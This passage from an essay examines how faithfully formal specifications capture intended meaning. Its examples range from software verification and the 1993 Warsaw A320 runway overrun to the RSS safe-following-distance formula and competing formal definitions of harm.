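Memory safety means, roughly, that a program only uses memory that belongs to it. The requirement is the same for an image viewer and a bank's server, so people can state it once, review it thoroughly and reuse it. Reuse raises the catch rate c in r = d × (1 − c), because every project that relies on the statement is another chance to find a mistake in it. Mathlib's definitions benefit from reuse in the same way.

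There is no ready-made way to specify that software does what its users want. An online shop can wrongly accept the same discount code twice without crashing or accessing memory it shouldn't. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls errors like this logic bugs, meaning that the software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. They rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. To catch them, a tool needs to know those rules, which are different for every program.

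Some properties are specific to one type of software but have definitions that a whole field shares. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs about the code that the messaging app Signal uses for encryption. The properties include forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes safe again some time after an attacker loses access. Cryptographers have argued about such definitions for decades, so a specification has a shared definition to be faithful to.

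Stating these properties for real machine code takes far more text than stating the no-crash property. An AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which are the specifications and a formal description of the processor. That is several times what Buzzard counts as essential for stating the classification of finite simple groups. The processor description can be reused for other programs, but the remaining lines are mostly about Signal.

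A program-specific property can also be very short. Category Labs proved that, on one blockchain, any transaction the network accepts can still pay its fees when the network executes it. If an account cannot pay at that point, the network stops processing the whole block. A property this short is easy to check against what people meant. The first proof was about a model of the system and took four person-weeks.

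AI systems now write many program-specific specifications, and their error rates vary as widely as those for theorems. On the small programming problems in the CLEVER benchmark, Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications 98.8% of the time, according to a summary on ScienceToStartup, although the benchmark's own scoring accepted only 81.3%. Taken at face value, the higher figure means an error rate of about 1%, lower than for any theorem benchmark that An and colleagues audited. So software specifications are not always harder to get right than theorems. These small problems are similar to sorting, in that everybody agrees on what the program should do.

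Real systems are much harder to specify. In a benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus describe, researchers asked Claude for a formal specification of how the database etcd implements the well-known protocol Raft. Claude returned more or less the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every automatic check but described the textbook protocol and had little to do with etcd. Across leading models, the specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code. Another study found that AI-written specifications for Rust programs left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones, and that AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

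### Software without a specification

For most software, there is no settled informal meaning to translate into a formal specification. Nobody may ever have decided what a calendar app should do when two people move the same meeting at the same moment, so whoever writes the specification has to decide. Tolmach and Klaus show that even a component as basic as a queue shared by several parts of a program requires such decisions. Before proving anything, somebody has to choose whether to prove memory safety, first-in-first-out order or something else, which operations to treat as a single step, and whether the computer can run out of memory.

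If this is right, the error rate for full specifications of ordinary software is undefined rather than higher than the mathematical rate, because there is no intended meaning to measure against. Users can still get a program they dislike. The lack of an intended meaning also means that making proofs easier to find doesn't remove the hard part. Keles points out that an AI system can search for a proof for weeks once a formal specification exists, and Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects the difficulty to move to defining the specification correctly. Some real software has a full specification, such as seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines, but that specification took experts years. Raft also has a formal specification, but Antithesis, a testing company, argues that such specifications are rarely complete and that real code is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions.

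The main reply is that a specification can be worth proving without being complete. We can want an XML library not to crash without knowing what it is for. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues used tests instead of proofs. Their AI agent guessed general properties that a piece of code should have, tested them on many inputs, and found real bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, some of the most widely used Python packages. A guessed property may be wrong, but that only wastes the time of whoever investigates the false alarm. The same error in the specification of a program that people rely on could do much more harm, particularly if the property is too weak and nothing reveals the error.

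The reply seems right within its limits, and it fits the evidence from the 123 libraries well. It supports claims such as "no file under 64 MB can crash this program" but not "this program is correct", and people easily mistake the first for the second. According to kirancodes.me, lean-zip's admirers presented it as verified from end to end and free of implementation bugs. The theorem about compression was true and faithful, but no theorems covered the archive reader, which crashed.

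## Safety rules about the physical world

The theorems about Signal, lean-zip and the fuzz-tested libraries concern what a program does with data. A rule for an aircraft or a car also concerns the physical world, which a computer can observe only through sensors. The rule's writer has to choose something measurable to represent a fact like "the aircraft has landed" or "the car can stop in time". Most of these writers are experts who know that lives depend on their choices, so their mistakes are a fairer test of safety specifications than the slips in a neglected benchmark.

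### "On the ground" at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One passenger and one of the two pilots died. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), by the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, reconstructs the landing second by second from the flight recorders.

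An A320 has wheel brakes, ground spoilers and thrust reversers to slow it down on the runway. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on the wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards. Either could bring down an aircraft in flight, so the designers wanted them to work only on the ground. They expressed this as a condition on sensors in the two main landing gears, left (L) and right (R). Let C mean that the gear's shock absorber is compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg, and let W be the gear's wheel speed in knots. Once the pilots have selected the devices,

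- the spoilers extend if (C_L and C_R) or (W_L > 72 and W_R > 72);
- the reversers deploy if C_L and C_R.

This looks like a sensible definition of being on the ground, because an aircraft in the air has no load on its wheels and nothing to turn them.

Other pilots had reported wind shear, a sudden change of wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. A weather front was passing over the airport, and the aircraft had a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot banked slightly to the right to counter the crosswind, and the right wheels touched first, 770 m along the 2,800 m runway. Three seconds later the aircraft was almost level, but it was still moving so fast that the wings carried much of its weight, and the left shock absorber did not compress enough to count.

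The wheel-speed alternative did not help either. Water covered the runway, and three of the four main tyres were badly worn. The investigators thought the aircraft was probably aquaplaning from the start, with its tyres sliding on water instead of rolling. It was moving at more than 150 knots, but its wheels were apparently turning at less than 72 knots.

The left shock absorber compressed 1,525 m along the runway, nine seconds after the aircraft first touched down. The spoilers and reversers then worked as designed. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit the embankment 90 m further on.

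The aircraft covered 755 m of runway in those nine seconds. Over the rest of the landing it decelerated at about 2.1 m/s² on average. If it had decelerated at that rate from first contact, it would have stopped roughly 200 m before the end of the runway, though the wet surface makes this a very rough estimate. The logic was also partly circular. Spoilers help put an aircraft's weight on its wheels, but these spoilers could not extend until the weight was there or the wheels were turning fast enough.

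The investigators found that the aircraft had been serviceable, and the software did what its designers had specified. Their mistake was to treat a condition on sensors as equivalent to a fact about the aircraft. People wanted two things from the rule:

1. if the devices deploy, the aircraft is on the ground;
2. if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilots have selected the devices, the devices deploy.

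The sensor condition met the first requirement well but failed the second. It was a conservative specification, meaning it was deliberately stronger than the intended property so that meeting it would guarantee that property. The extra strength would be harmless in a true theorem, but an aircraft faces a hazard on each side. A condition strict enough to prevent spoilers from opening in flight can also keep them shut on a wet runway. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* lists a case of the reverse mistake. In 1999, the landing engine of NASA's Mars Polar Lander shut down too early because the software misinterpreted a signal as a landing.

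Even "on the ground" is vaguer than it sounds. For several seconds the aircraft's right wheels were on the runway, its left wheels were touching lightly if at all, and its wings were still producing a lot of lift. Engineers could reasonably disagree about whether it had landed. For the passengers, it mattered whether braking was safer than not braking, which is harder to measure than the load on a shock absorber.

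The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident. The crew did not react to the tailwind shown on their instruments, and they could still have climbed away and tried again. The commission mentioned the braking logic second, as a limit on what the crew could do. The pilots could not override the lock, and the commission recommended that Airbus look into an emergency override. An override might have helped at Warsaw, but it would also let a confused crew deploy the reversers in the air.

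### A safe following distance

Automated cars need a rule for how far to stay behind the car in front. Traffic law has one, but usually without a number. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, for example, requires drivers to keep far enough back to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front suddenly slows down or stops. To formalize this rule, somebody has to decide how quickly the vehicle in front might slow down.

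The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a rule that people could prove things about because test driving is too slow. They estimate that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that it causes at most one death per billion hours, and would have to start again whenever a line of its planning software changed.

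RSS formalizes an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It starts from five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. The aim is that a car never causes an accident. RSS doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing if they swerve into it.

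Even the rule against hitting someone from behind needed care. An obvious first draft would make the rear car responsible for any such collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine two cars driving slowly up a hill when the front car slows, rolls backwards and hits the one behind. Under the draft, the rear car would be responsible. They therefore dealt first with cars that only move forwards, and wrote a separate definition for cars moving towards each other. The repair resembles excluding zeros from Fermat's Last Theorem, except that the draft was tested against common sense about blame.

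The definition of a safe distance considers the worst case that the rule allows. The front car brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can. The rear car keeps accelerating until its reaction time is over, and then brakes only as hard as it is sure to manage. It must still stop in time. This gives

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the braking it is sure to achieve, and B is the hardest braking of the front car, which the proof assumes to be greater than b. The rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² while reacting and then needs (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) to stop. The front car stops within v_f² / (2B), which the rear car can subtract.

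Suppose that both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the reaction time is 1 s, a is 2 m/s², B is 8 m/s² and b is 4 m/s². Then

d = 30 + 1 + 32²/8 − 30²/16 = 31 + 128 − 56.25 ≈ 103 m.

The table shows what happens when only the braking figures change.

| Braking the rear car is sure of (b) | Hardest braking of the front car (B) | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 103 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 60 m |
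| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 114 m |
| 4 m/s² | unlimited | 159 m |

At this speed, 60 m is the two-second gap many drivers learn to keep, and 103 m is a gap of almost three and a half seconds. Both distances come from the same proved formula.

Suppose a car's following distance of 60 m is based on b = 6 m/s², but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². If everything else goes as badly as the rule allows, it hits the stationary car in front at about 18 m/s (65 km/h). The proof is still valid, because it covers only cars that brake at 6 m/s² or more.

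Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof also fails if the front car brakes harder than B, and that the car behind cannot know the exact figure. The safest choice is to put no limit on B, which means treating every car ahead as if it were already stopped, but traffic could not flow normally that way. They suggest that regulators set the numbers, perhaps with different values for wet roads, ice and snow. A car would then have to detect ice, and its ice detector would raise the same problem as the landing-gear sensors at Warsaw.

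The choice of B therefore depends partly on how much risk to accept to keep traffic moving. The law doesn't settle the choice, and no test would show that a value of 8 is faithful and 10 is not. Standards of reasonable care also change as courts rule on past accidents.

### Proofs about the rule

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the following-distance rule with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. They proved that cars obeying the rule never collide, whether driving in the same direction or towards each other. They also proved that the distance is minimal: if the gap is any shorter, a collision becomes possible. Within the model, the formula is therefore neither too weak nor too strong, so any remaining fault must be in the model.

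The model leaves out tyre friction. Including it would give equations of motion without exact solutions and make the proofs much harder. Strauss and Mitsch cite other work that extends RSS to slopes and varying road conditions. They proved the rule against hitting someone from behind, but not the rules for sideways movement, such as the rule against cutting in recklessly. Their proofs for motion along the lane assume that a car stops and changes gear before it reverses direction, but a car can drift left and then right without stopping. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a 2022 introduction to the logical foundations of RSS, lists further work on swerving, uncertain perception and fitting the parameters to recorded human driving.

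According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), RSS described the motion of cars in equations but did not state the obligations in a logical language, so nobody could derive what followed from them. The paper addresses this with deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. It treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as depending on what a particular society accepts. If so, a specification that is faithful in one country may be unfaithful in another. The paper does not cover general traffic law.

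What people can prove also affects which rules they write. Many drivers speed up a little when somebody races up behind them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring this but decided against it because a car might then have to accelerate for the driver behind and brake for the driver in front. Resolving such conflicts would mean analysing all the cars together instead of in pairs, which takes more computation and a different kind of proof. The rule without this requirement is easier to verify and may well be better, but being easier to verify is not evidence that it matches the duty of care.

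One partial remedy is to check the model's assumptions while the car is driving. Strauss and Mitsch used a method that turns the verified model into a monitor, a program that raises an alarm when the car's behavior no longer fits the model. In a simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one step after it should have started braking. The monitor detected the error early enough that immediate braking would have prevented the crash. A monitor would help less if the value of b were wrong, because the mismatch would show only once the car was braking too weakly, and by then the gap might already be too short.

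### Where safety-related faults come from

We can't tell from one accident and one rule how often safety requirements are wrong. Robyn Lutz's classic 1993 study examined software errors that engineers found during late testing of NASA's Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. According to a 2017 blog post with the same title as her paper, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz counted 87 safety-related errors for Voyager and 122 for Galileo. In about half of them (52% and 47%), the software had the required function but performed it incorrectly.

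Apart from faults in the interfaces between components, the main cause was that people had not recognized or understood a requirement. Nearly half of these errors involved a missing requirement. Lutz also found that 73% of faults in conditions, which were nearly always wrong values or limits, were safety-related. The 72 knots at Warsaw and the b and B of RSS are values of this kind.

These figures do not give the share of safety-related faults that come from wrong specifications, because some developers misunderstood correct requirements. They do support Lutz's conclusion that safety-related errors tend to start earlier, in the requirements, while other errors more often start in the design. Slides published by NASA (2016) report that among software faults in general, coding, interface and integration faults were about as common as requirements and design faults, or more common. This is compatible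 with Lutz's conclusion, since the slides were not limited to faults that could endanger a mission.

The newer figures come from Prokop, a software specialist at NASA, who categorized 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, mostly in aerospace. In 40% of them, extra code could have prevented the problem, usually by handling a situation nobody had anticipated or a requirement nobody had written. Only 18% were traditional programming errors, and none came from a compiler or programming language. In 85%, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping. Eight incidents began with unexpected sensor input, and Prokop judged that code was missing in seven of them. One involved the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software responded to faulty sensor readings in two crashes that killed 346 people.

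These percentages describe a list of known failures, chosen and classified with hindsight, so they are not error rates for specifications. The list omits Warsaw, for example. Prokop is also wary of blaming all the missing code on bad requirements. In 2007, the computers of F-22 fighters crashed when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line on their first overseas deployment. A requirement could have covered this, but Prokop doubts that requirements are ever that detailed in practice and suggests that realistic testing might have been a better way to find the problem.

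### What careful engineering catches

Safety rules receive much more scrutiny than most theorem statements because the stakes are high. NASA's software handbook prescribes methods for analysing requirements and calls for safety analysis while engineers are still writing them. A guide by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, includes two complementary ways to look for hazards. Analysts can use a fault tree to work backwards from a bad outcome to the combinations of events that could produce it, or a failure modes and effects analysis to work forwards from a component failure to its consequences.

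Both methods depend on the outcomes and failures that people think to include. A fault tree for "the reversers deploy in flight" would make the A320's condition look excellent. A tree for "the aircraft cannot brake after touching down" could have exposed the flaw, but only if somebody had thought of a fast landing on one set of wheels, with the runway wet enough to keep those wheels from turning. A failure modes analysis might have missed the case, since no component failed.

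Independently written backup software can also fail along with the main software. Prokop cites an experiment in which several programs written from the same specification failed together substantially more often than independent failures would have produced. If the specification omits a case, every program written from it can omit that case too, just as dozens of proof checkers can all accept a proof of the wrong statement. Prokop therefore recommends that a backup meant to differ from the main software start from different requirements and stay independent of it through verification.

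Some errors appear only in use. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, argue that engineers of spacecraft and other critical systems keep discovering requirements after deployment, however good the early process was. Accident investigators discover some of these requirements. At Warsaw, they compared the braking condition with what had happened to a real aircraft, which is a much harder test than comparing it with a document. Such investigations give safety engineers something like the ground truth that mathematicians have, but only for cases that have already gone wrong.

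The lessons don't always reach the next designer, either. In December 2012, a Tupolev Tu-204 overran the runway at Moscow's Vnukovo airport, killing five of the eight people on board. Prokop attributes the crash to unanticipated landing circumstances combined with features of the aircraft's design, and classes it as an "unknown-unknown", something nobody could have discovered beforehand with reasonable effort. That classification is generous if the mechanism was as close to Warsaw's as the description suggests, because the Warsaw report had been available for 18 years.

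## Formal definitions of harm

The A320's braking rule and the formula for a safe following distance do not mention harm. Each deals with one kind of accident that everybody already agreed was bad. A system that gives medical advice or manages savings could hurt people in many more ways, so some researchers want a definition of harm itself that a machine could apply. Two groups each published an exact definition in 2022, and in some cases the two definitions give opposite answers.

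### Worse off than otherwise

Both groups started from what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, which holds that an act harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, puts this in terms of possible worlds, where an event is harmful overall for someone if they would be better off in the closest possible world without it. Because the comparison is with what would have happened rather than what came before, a doctor who slows an incurable disease does not harm the patient, even though the patient gets worse.

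Two kinds of case cause trouble for this account. The first is preemption, where a second cause would have done the damage anyway. In the philosopher Ben Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died even without the heart attack, so on this account it did not harm him. The second is failing to help. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin is worse off than he would otherwise have been, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, but hardly anyone would say that he did.

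According to de Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, Bradley considers the counterfactual account the most plausible available but thinks these two problems are fatal to it. In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), he called the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions.

Other philosophers keep the concept of harm. Hanna has tried to defend the counterfactual account against both problems. According to *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, at least eleven philosophers have defended some version of a causal account, on which an event harms you if it causes you to be in a bad state. The paper concludes that probably neither the counterfactual nor the causal account is true. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, counts both a loss of well-being and the presence of ill-being as harm. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, rejects several existing accounts and proposes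 another.

### Two formal accounts

The authors of both 2022 definitions noticed that these puzzles closely resemble older puzzles about causation, which already had formal treatments.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual account into a formula. It needs a causal model, which gives the outcome each person would have under each action, and a default action to compare with. If someone in circumstances x receives action a and ends up with outcome y, the harm is

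h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)),

where the sum runs over every possible outcome y*. Here ā is the default action, and Y_ā is the outcome the person would have had under it. P is the probability of that outcome, given what actually happened, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The max means that only outcomes better than the real one count. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between a and ā.

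Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility d instead of a default action. Roughly, d is how well off the person could expect to be. An action x that leads to outcome o harms the person if

1. u(o) < d, and
2. for some alternative action x′ and some outcome o′ with u(o) < u(o′), doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

Here u is the person's utility. The second condition relies on Halpern's definition of causation. Doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′ if

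[X ← x′, W ← w] O = o′,

which means that if x′ replaced x while some set of other facts W stayed as they actually were, the outcome would be o′. In Batman's case, one fact is that the cannonball did not kill him, since he was already dead. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him.

Beckers and colleagues call a harm strict if it also meets a third condition, that the person would have been at least as well off if x′ had replaced x with nothing held fixed.

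### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate their definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Either way, 80% of patients survive, but Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

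Their formula explains this preference. With no treatment as the default, and survival worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is the share of patients who die with the treatment but would have lived without it. Treatment 1 makes no one worse off, so its harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills the 20% of patients who are allergic. In the model, the allergy is unrelated to the disease, so half of the allergic patients would have survived untreated, and the harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. The benefits are 30% for Treatment 1 and 40% for Treatment 2, so each has a net benefit of 30 percentage points over no treatment.

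Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, who proposed the causal definition, work through the same example in *Quantifying Harm* (2022) and get different numbers. They compare all the options at once and take being cured as the default. Treatment 2 causes every death that follows it, because it kills patients before the disease can. Treatment 1 causes a death only if the patient would have survived with treatment 2, so the probability that it causes a death is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. The last column applies the same reasoning to leaving everybody untreated.

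| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Harmed, by the counterfactual definition | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Harmed, by the causal definition | 16% | 20% | 46% |

Beckers and colleagues object that, with the first paper's default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Minimizing harm would then favor no treatment over treatment 2. Richens and colleagues instead choose the action with the highest value of U − λh, where λ expresses how much worse it is to cause a loss than to miss a gain of the same size. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so treatment 2 is better when λ is below 3. The mathematics does not determine λ. In a model of a real antipsychotic drug, raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day.

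Richens and colleagues reply that 16% is a strange figure for a drug that leaves no patient worse off than they would be without it. Doctors would normally say that treatment 1 is less effective than treatment 2 for those patients, not that it harms them. Both positions seem reasonable to me as answers to different questions, one about the drug and one about the doctor's choice between drugs.

Even with the first definition, a clinical trial could not tell us which treatment does more harm. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) point out in *Counterfactual Harm* that nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. Trials of both treatments would show 80% survival, against 50% without treatment, and those results are compatible with any harm rate from 0% to 20%. If only patients who would have died anyway were allergic to treatment 2, it would harm nobody.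 If only patients who would have recovered were allergic, it would harm 20%. The 10% figure assumes that the allergy and the disease are unrelated.

### Where the definitions disagree

Both definitions can give the expected answer that Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs. Richens and colleagues make keeping the clubs the default action, while Beckers and colleagues set the default utility to Robin's utility without them. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, both definitions could use a different default, and Batman would then have harmed him. Beckers and colleagues similarly suggest that a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in European countries where nobody expects one, although the causal structure is identical in both cases.

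The definitions give different results in other cases. Richens and colleagues constructed the first three cases in this table, and the fourth is an objection from Beckers and colleagues.

| Case | Counterfactual definition | Causal definition |
|---|---|---|
| An officer does not rescue a drowning soldier, who would have died either way | No harm | Harm |
| Alice does not give Bob a golf club, which would have scared off a robber | No harm | Harm |
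| A thief takes Bob's money, and a colleague then replaces it | Harm, if the analyst ignores the repayment | No harm, if the default is the money Bob had |
| A patient reacts badly to the treatment that guidelines recommend | Harm compared with no treatment, none compared with the recommended one | Harm |

In the first case, two enemy sharpshooters are watching the river. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The causal definition lets us hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. If we then imagine a rescue attempt, neither sharpshooter fires and the soldier lives, so by this definition the officer harmed him. It also counts as strict harm, because a real rescue attempt would have left the soldier no worse off. Holding facts fixed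 gave the right answer about Batman's heart attack, but it gives a very odd one here.

The second case depends on the default utility d. The robber clearly harmed Bob, so d has to be higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But Alice's decision led to the same outcome, and giving him the club would have led to a better one, so with the same d, she harmed him too. Beckers and colleagues allow the default to depend on the context, but Alice and the robber act in the same context, so this does not obviously help.

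Beckers and colleagues use the fourth case to argue that a default action is the wrong baseline. A doctor prescribes the standard medicine, and a very rare allergic reaction leaves the patient far worse off. If prescribing that medicine is the default action, the formula compares it with itself and finds no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a point of comparison and does not imply what the doctor should have done, so someone asking whether the medicine harmed the patient would compare it with giving no medicine.

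The two groups also disagree about preemption. Like the counterfactual account, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives no harm if Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have. Their second version therefore lets the analyst choose which causal paths to count. Leaving out Alice's effect on Eve gives the expected answer, that Alice harmed Bob. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets people tailor the result, and that nobody has given a principled way to choose the paths. Richens and colleagues reply that researchers who study causes routinely specify paths as part of their question.

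They support this with two stories that have the same causal model. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots him so that he dies without pain. Most people would probably say that Alice harmed Bob in the first story, and many would say that she didn't in the second. A formula that uses only the causal model and the utilities gives the same answer for both. Richens and colleagues conclude that the question "did Alice harm Bob?" has no unambiguous answer until someone specifies the kind of harm.

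The answer can also depend on which options the model includes. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, Bob's automated car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car, and he would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures him less than the collision would have. If the model's only options are hitting the fence and doing nothing, the car harmed Bob, but not strictly. Bob says he could have steered around the stationary car if his car had warned him. If the model adds a warning as a third option and assumes Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle the dispute, but they say their definition shows exactly what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about.

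### A ranking that goes in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud found a problem with comparing treatments two at a time. Their example is a hypothetical set of tuberculosis trials with six outcomes, ranked from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects). Outcomes 2 and 3 are drug-resistant infections, 4 is a latent infection, and 5 is a cure with side effects. The last two columns give the average result on two scales that keep this order. The values of the six outcomes are 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 on scale A, and 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 on scale B.

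| Option | Outcomes | Average on scale A | Average on scale B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest | 5.0 | 5.8 |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. A hospital that switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many people as it harms would therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But at least two thirds of patients do worse with weak antibiotics than with no treatment.

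The circle appears because the baseline moves after each switch. With one fixed default action, each treatment gets a single harm score, and single scores cannot form a circle. But hospitals update their standard treatment, and some work, such as *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still defines harm between pairs of actions.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if it lowers average utility. This definition avoids the circularity, and a trial can measure average utility, but the ranking of treatments then depends on the utility scale. Scale A puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and scale B reverses the order. Average utility also cannot distinguish the two treatments with the same survival rate, which was the reason for defining harm separately.

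### Test cases without a theorem

The extreme value theorem has many possible formal versions, and a proof can often show that two of them are equivalent. If they are not, comparing them with the textbook usually shows which one is wrong.

People can also compare definitions of harm by proof. Richens and colleagues explain how to get strict harm from their formula when there is one action, one outcome and no uncertainty. You calculate the harm for every possible default action, keep the largest result, and count it only if the person ended up below the default utility. So we can work out exactly where the definitions agree. No proof can show which is right about the officer on the riverbank, because the only evidence is what people think about the case.

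Stock examples help test definitions of harm, much as known theorems helped test Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Nearly everybody agrees about Batman's heart attack and Robin's golf clubs, and those two cases are enough to rule out the simple counterfactual account. But the zeta function also had a uniqueness theorem, which ruled out every alternative definition. Definitions of harm can be checked only against cases, and people start to disagree after the first few. Beckers and colleagues do not expect a unique correct model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats the causal and counterfactual accounts as two separate definitions.

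The disagreement shrinks once the question is specified more fully. "How many patients die who would have lived without this drug?" has a definite meaning, and the formula of Richens and colleagues captures it faithfully, even though nobody can observe the answer directly. "Does this drug do harm?" does not specify a baseline, so two specialists can formalize it differently without either making a mistake.

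### The claim that no specification can be complete

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues for a much stronger conclusion, that a complete specification of harm is impossible. The central theorem is

I(O; I) < H(O).

O is the ground truth, which labels every possible state of the world as harmful or harmless, and I is the information in the specification. H(O), the entropy of O, measures in bits how uncertain the label is without the specification. It is 1 bit if the two labels are equally likely. I(O; I), the mutual information, is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem means that the specification always leaves some uncertainty about the label.

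The proof sketch has two steps. First, O is external to the specification, so it contains information that is not in I. Second, a complete specification would determine O fully, which contradicts the first step. But by a standard identity,

I(O; I) = H(O) − H(O | I),

where H(O | I) is the uncertainty about O that remains once you know I. The theorem is just the claim that H(O | I) is greater than 0, and the first step already assumes this.

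A formal specification can capture something external to it, just as a notebook can record the result of a coin toss. What Fermat meant is external to Lean, yet Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem captures it. If being external made faithful specification impossible, theorems could not be stated faithfully either.

Young's later paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), adds the condition H(O) > 0, which the theorem needs because otherwise both sides are 0. The paper attributes the result to the externality of O and the data processing inequality, which says that processing data cannot add information about its source. That inequality can show only that the specification contains no more information than its source, not that it contains strictly less, so the theorem still depends on the assumption. Young acknowledges in the first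 paper that its assumptions about external reference could be challenged.

A more plausible idea behind the theorem is that no rule can match everyone's labels when people split evenly over a case. Young suggests estimating H(O) from how much people disagree when they label cases, such as decisions about which patients to treat first. But such disagreement is a reason to doubt that a single ground truth exists, and the theorem assumes one.

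Even if the theorem held, a conservative specification could still exclude every harmful state without capturing exactly which states are harmful. Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of how well aligned a system is. A specification that classes every state as harmful scores 0, the same as one that classes every state as harmless, even though the first excludes all harmful states and the second excludes none.

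*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a theorem that does not assume its conclusion in this way. The theorem gives a minimum number of bits about people's real values that a written objective must contain to be safe, which depends partly on how easily a capable agent could bring about each outcome. However, it assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so you could not infer anything about how bad it is to drown from how bad it is to die in a fire. Real values have far more pattern, which should make them easier to describe.

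### Naming the damage instead

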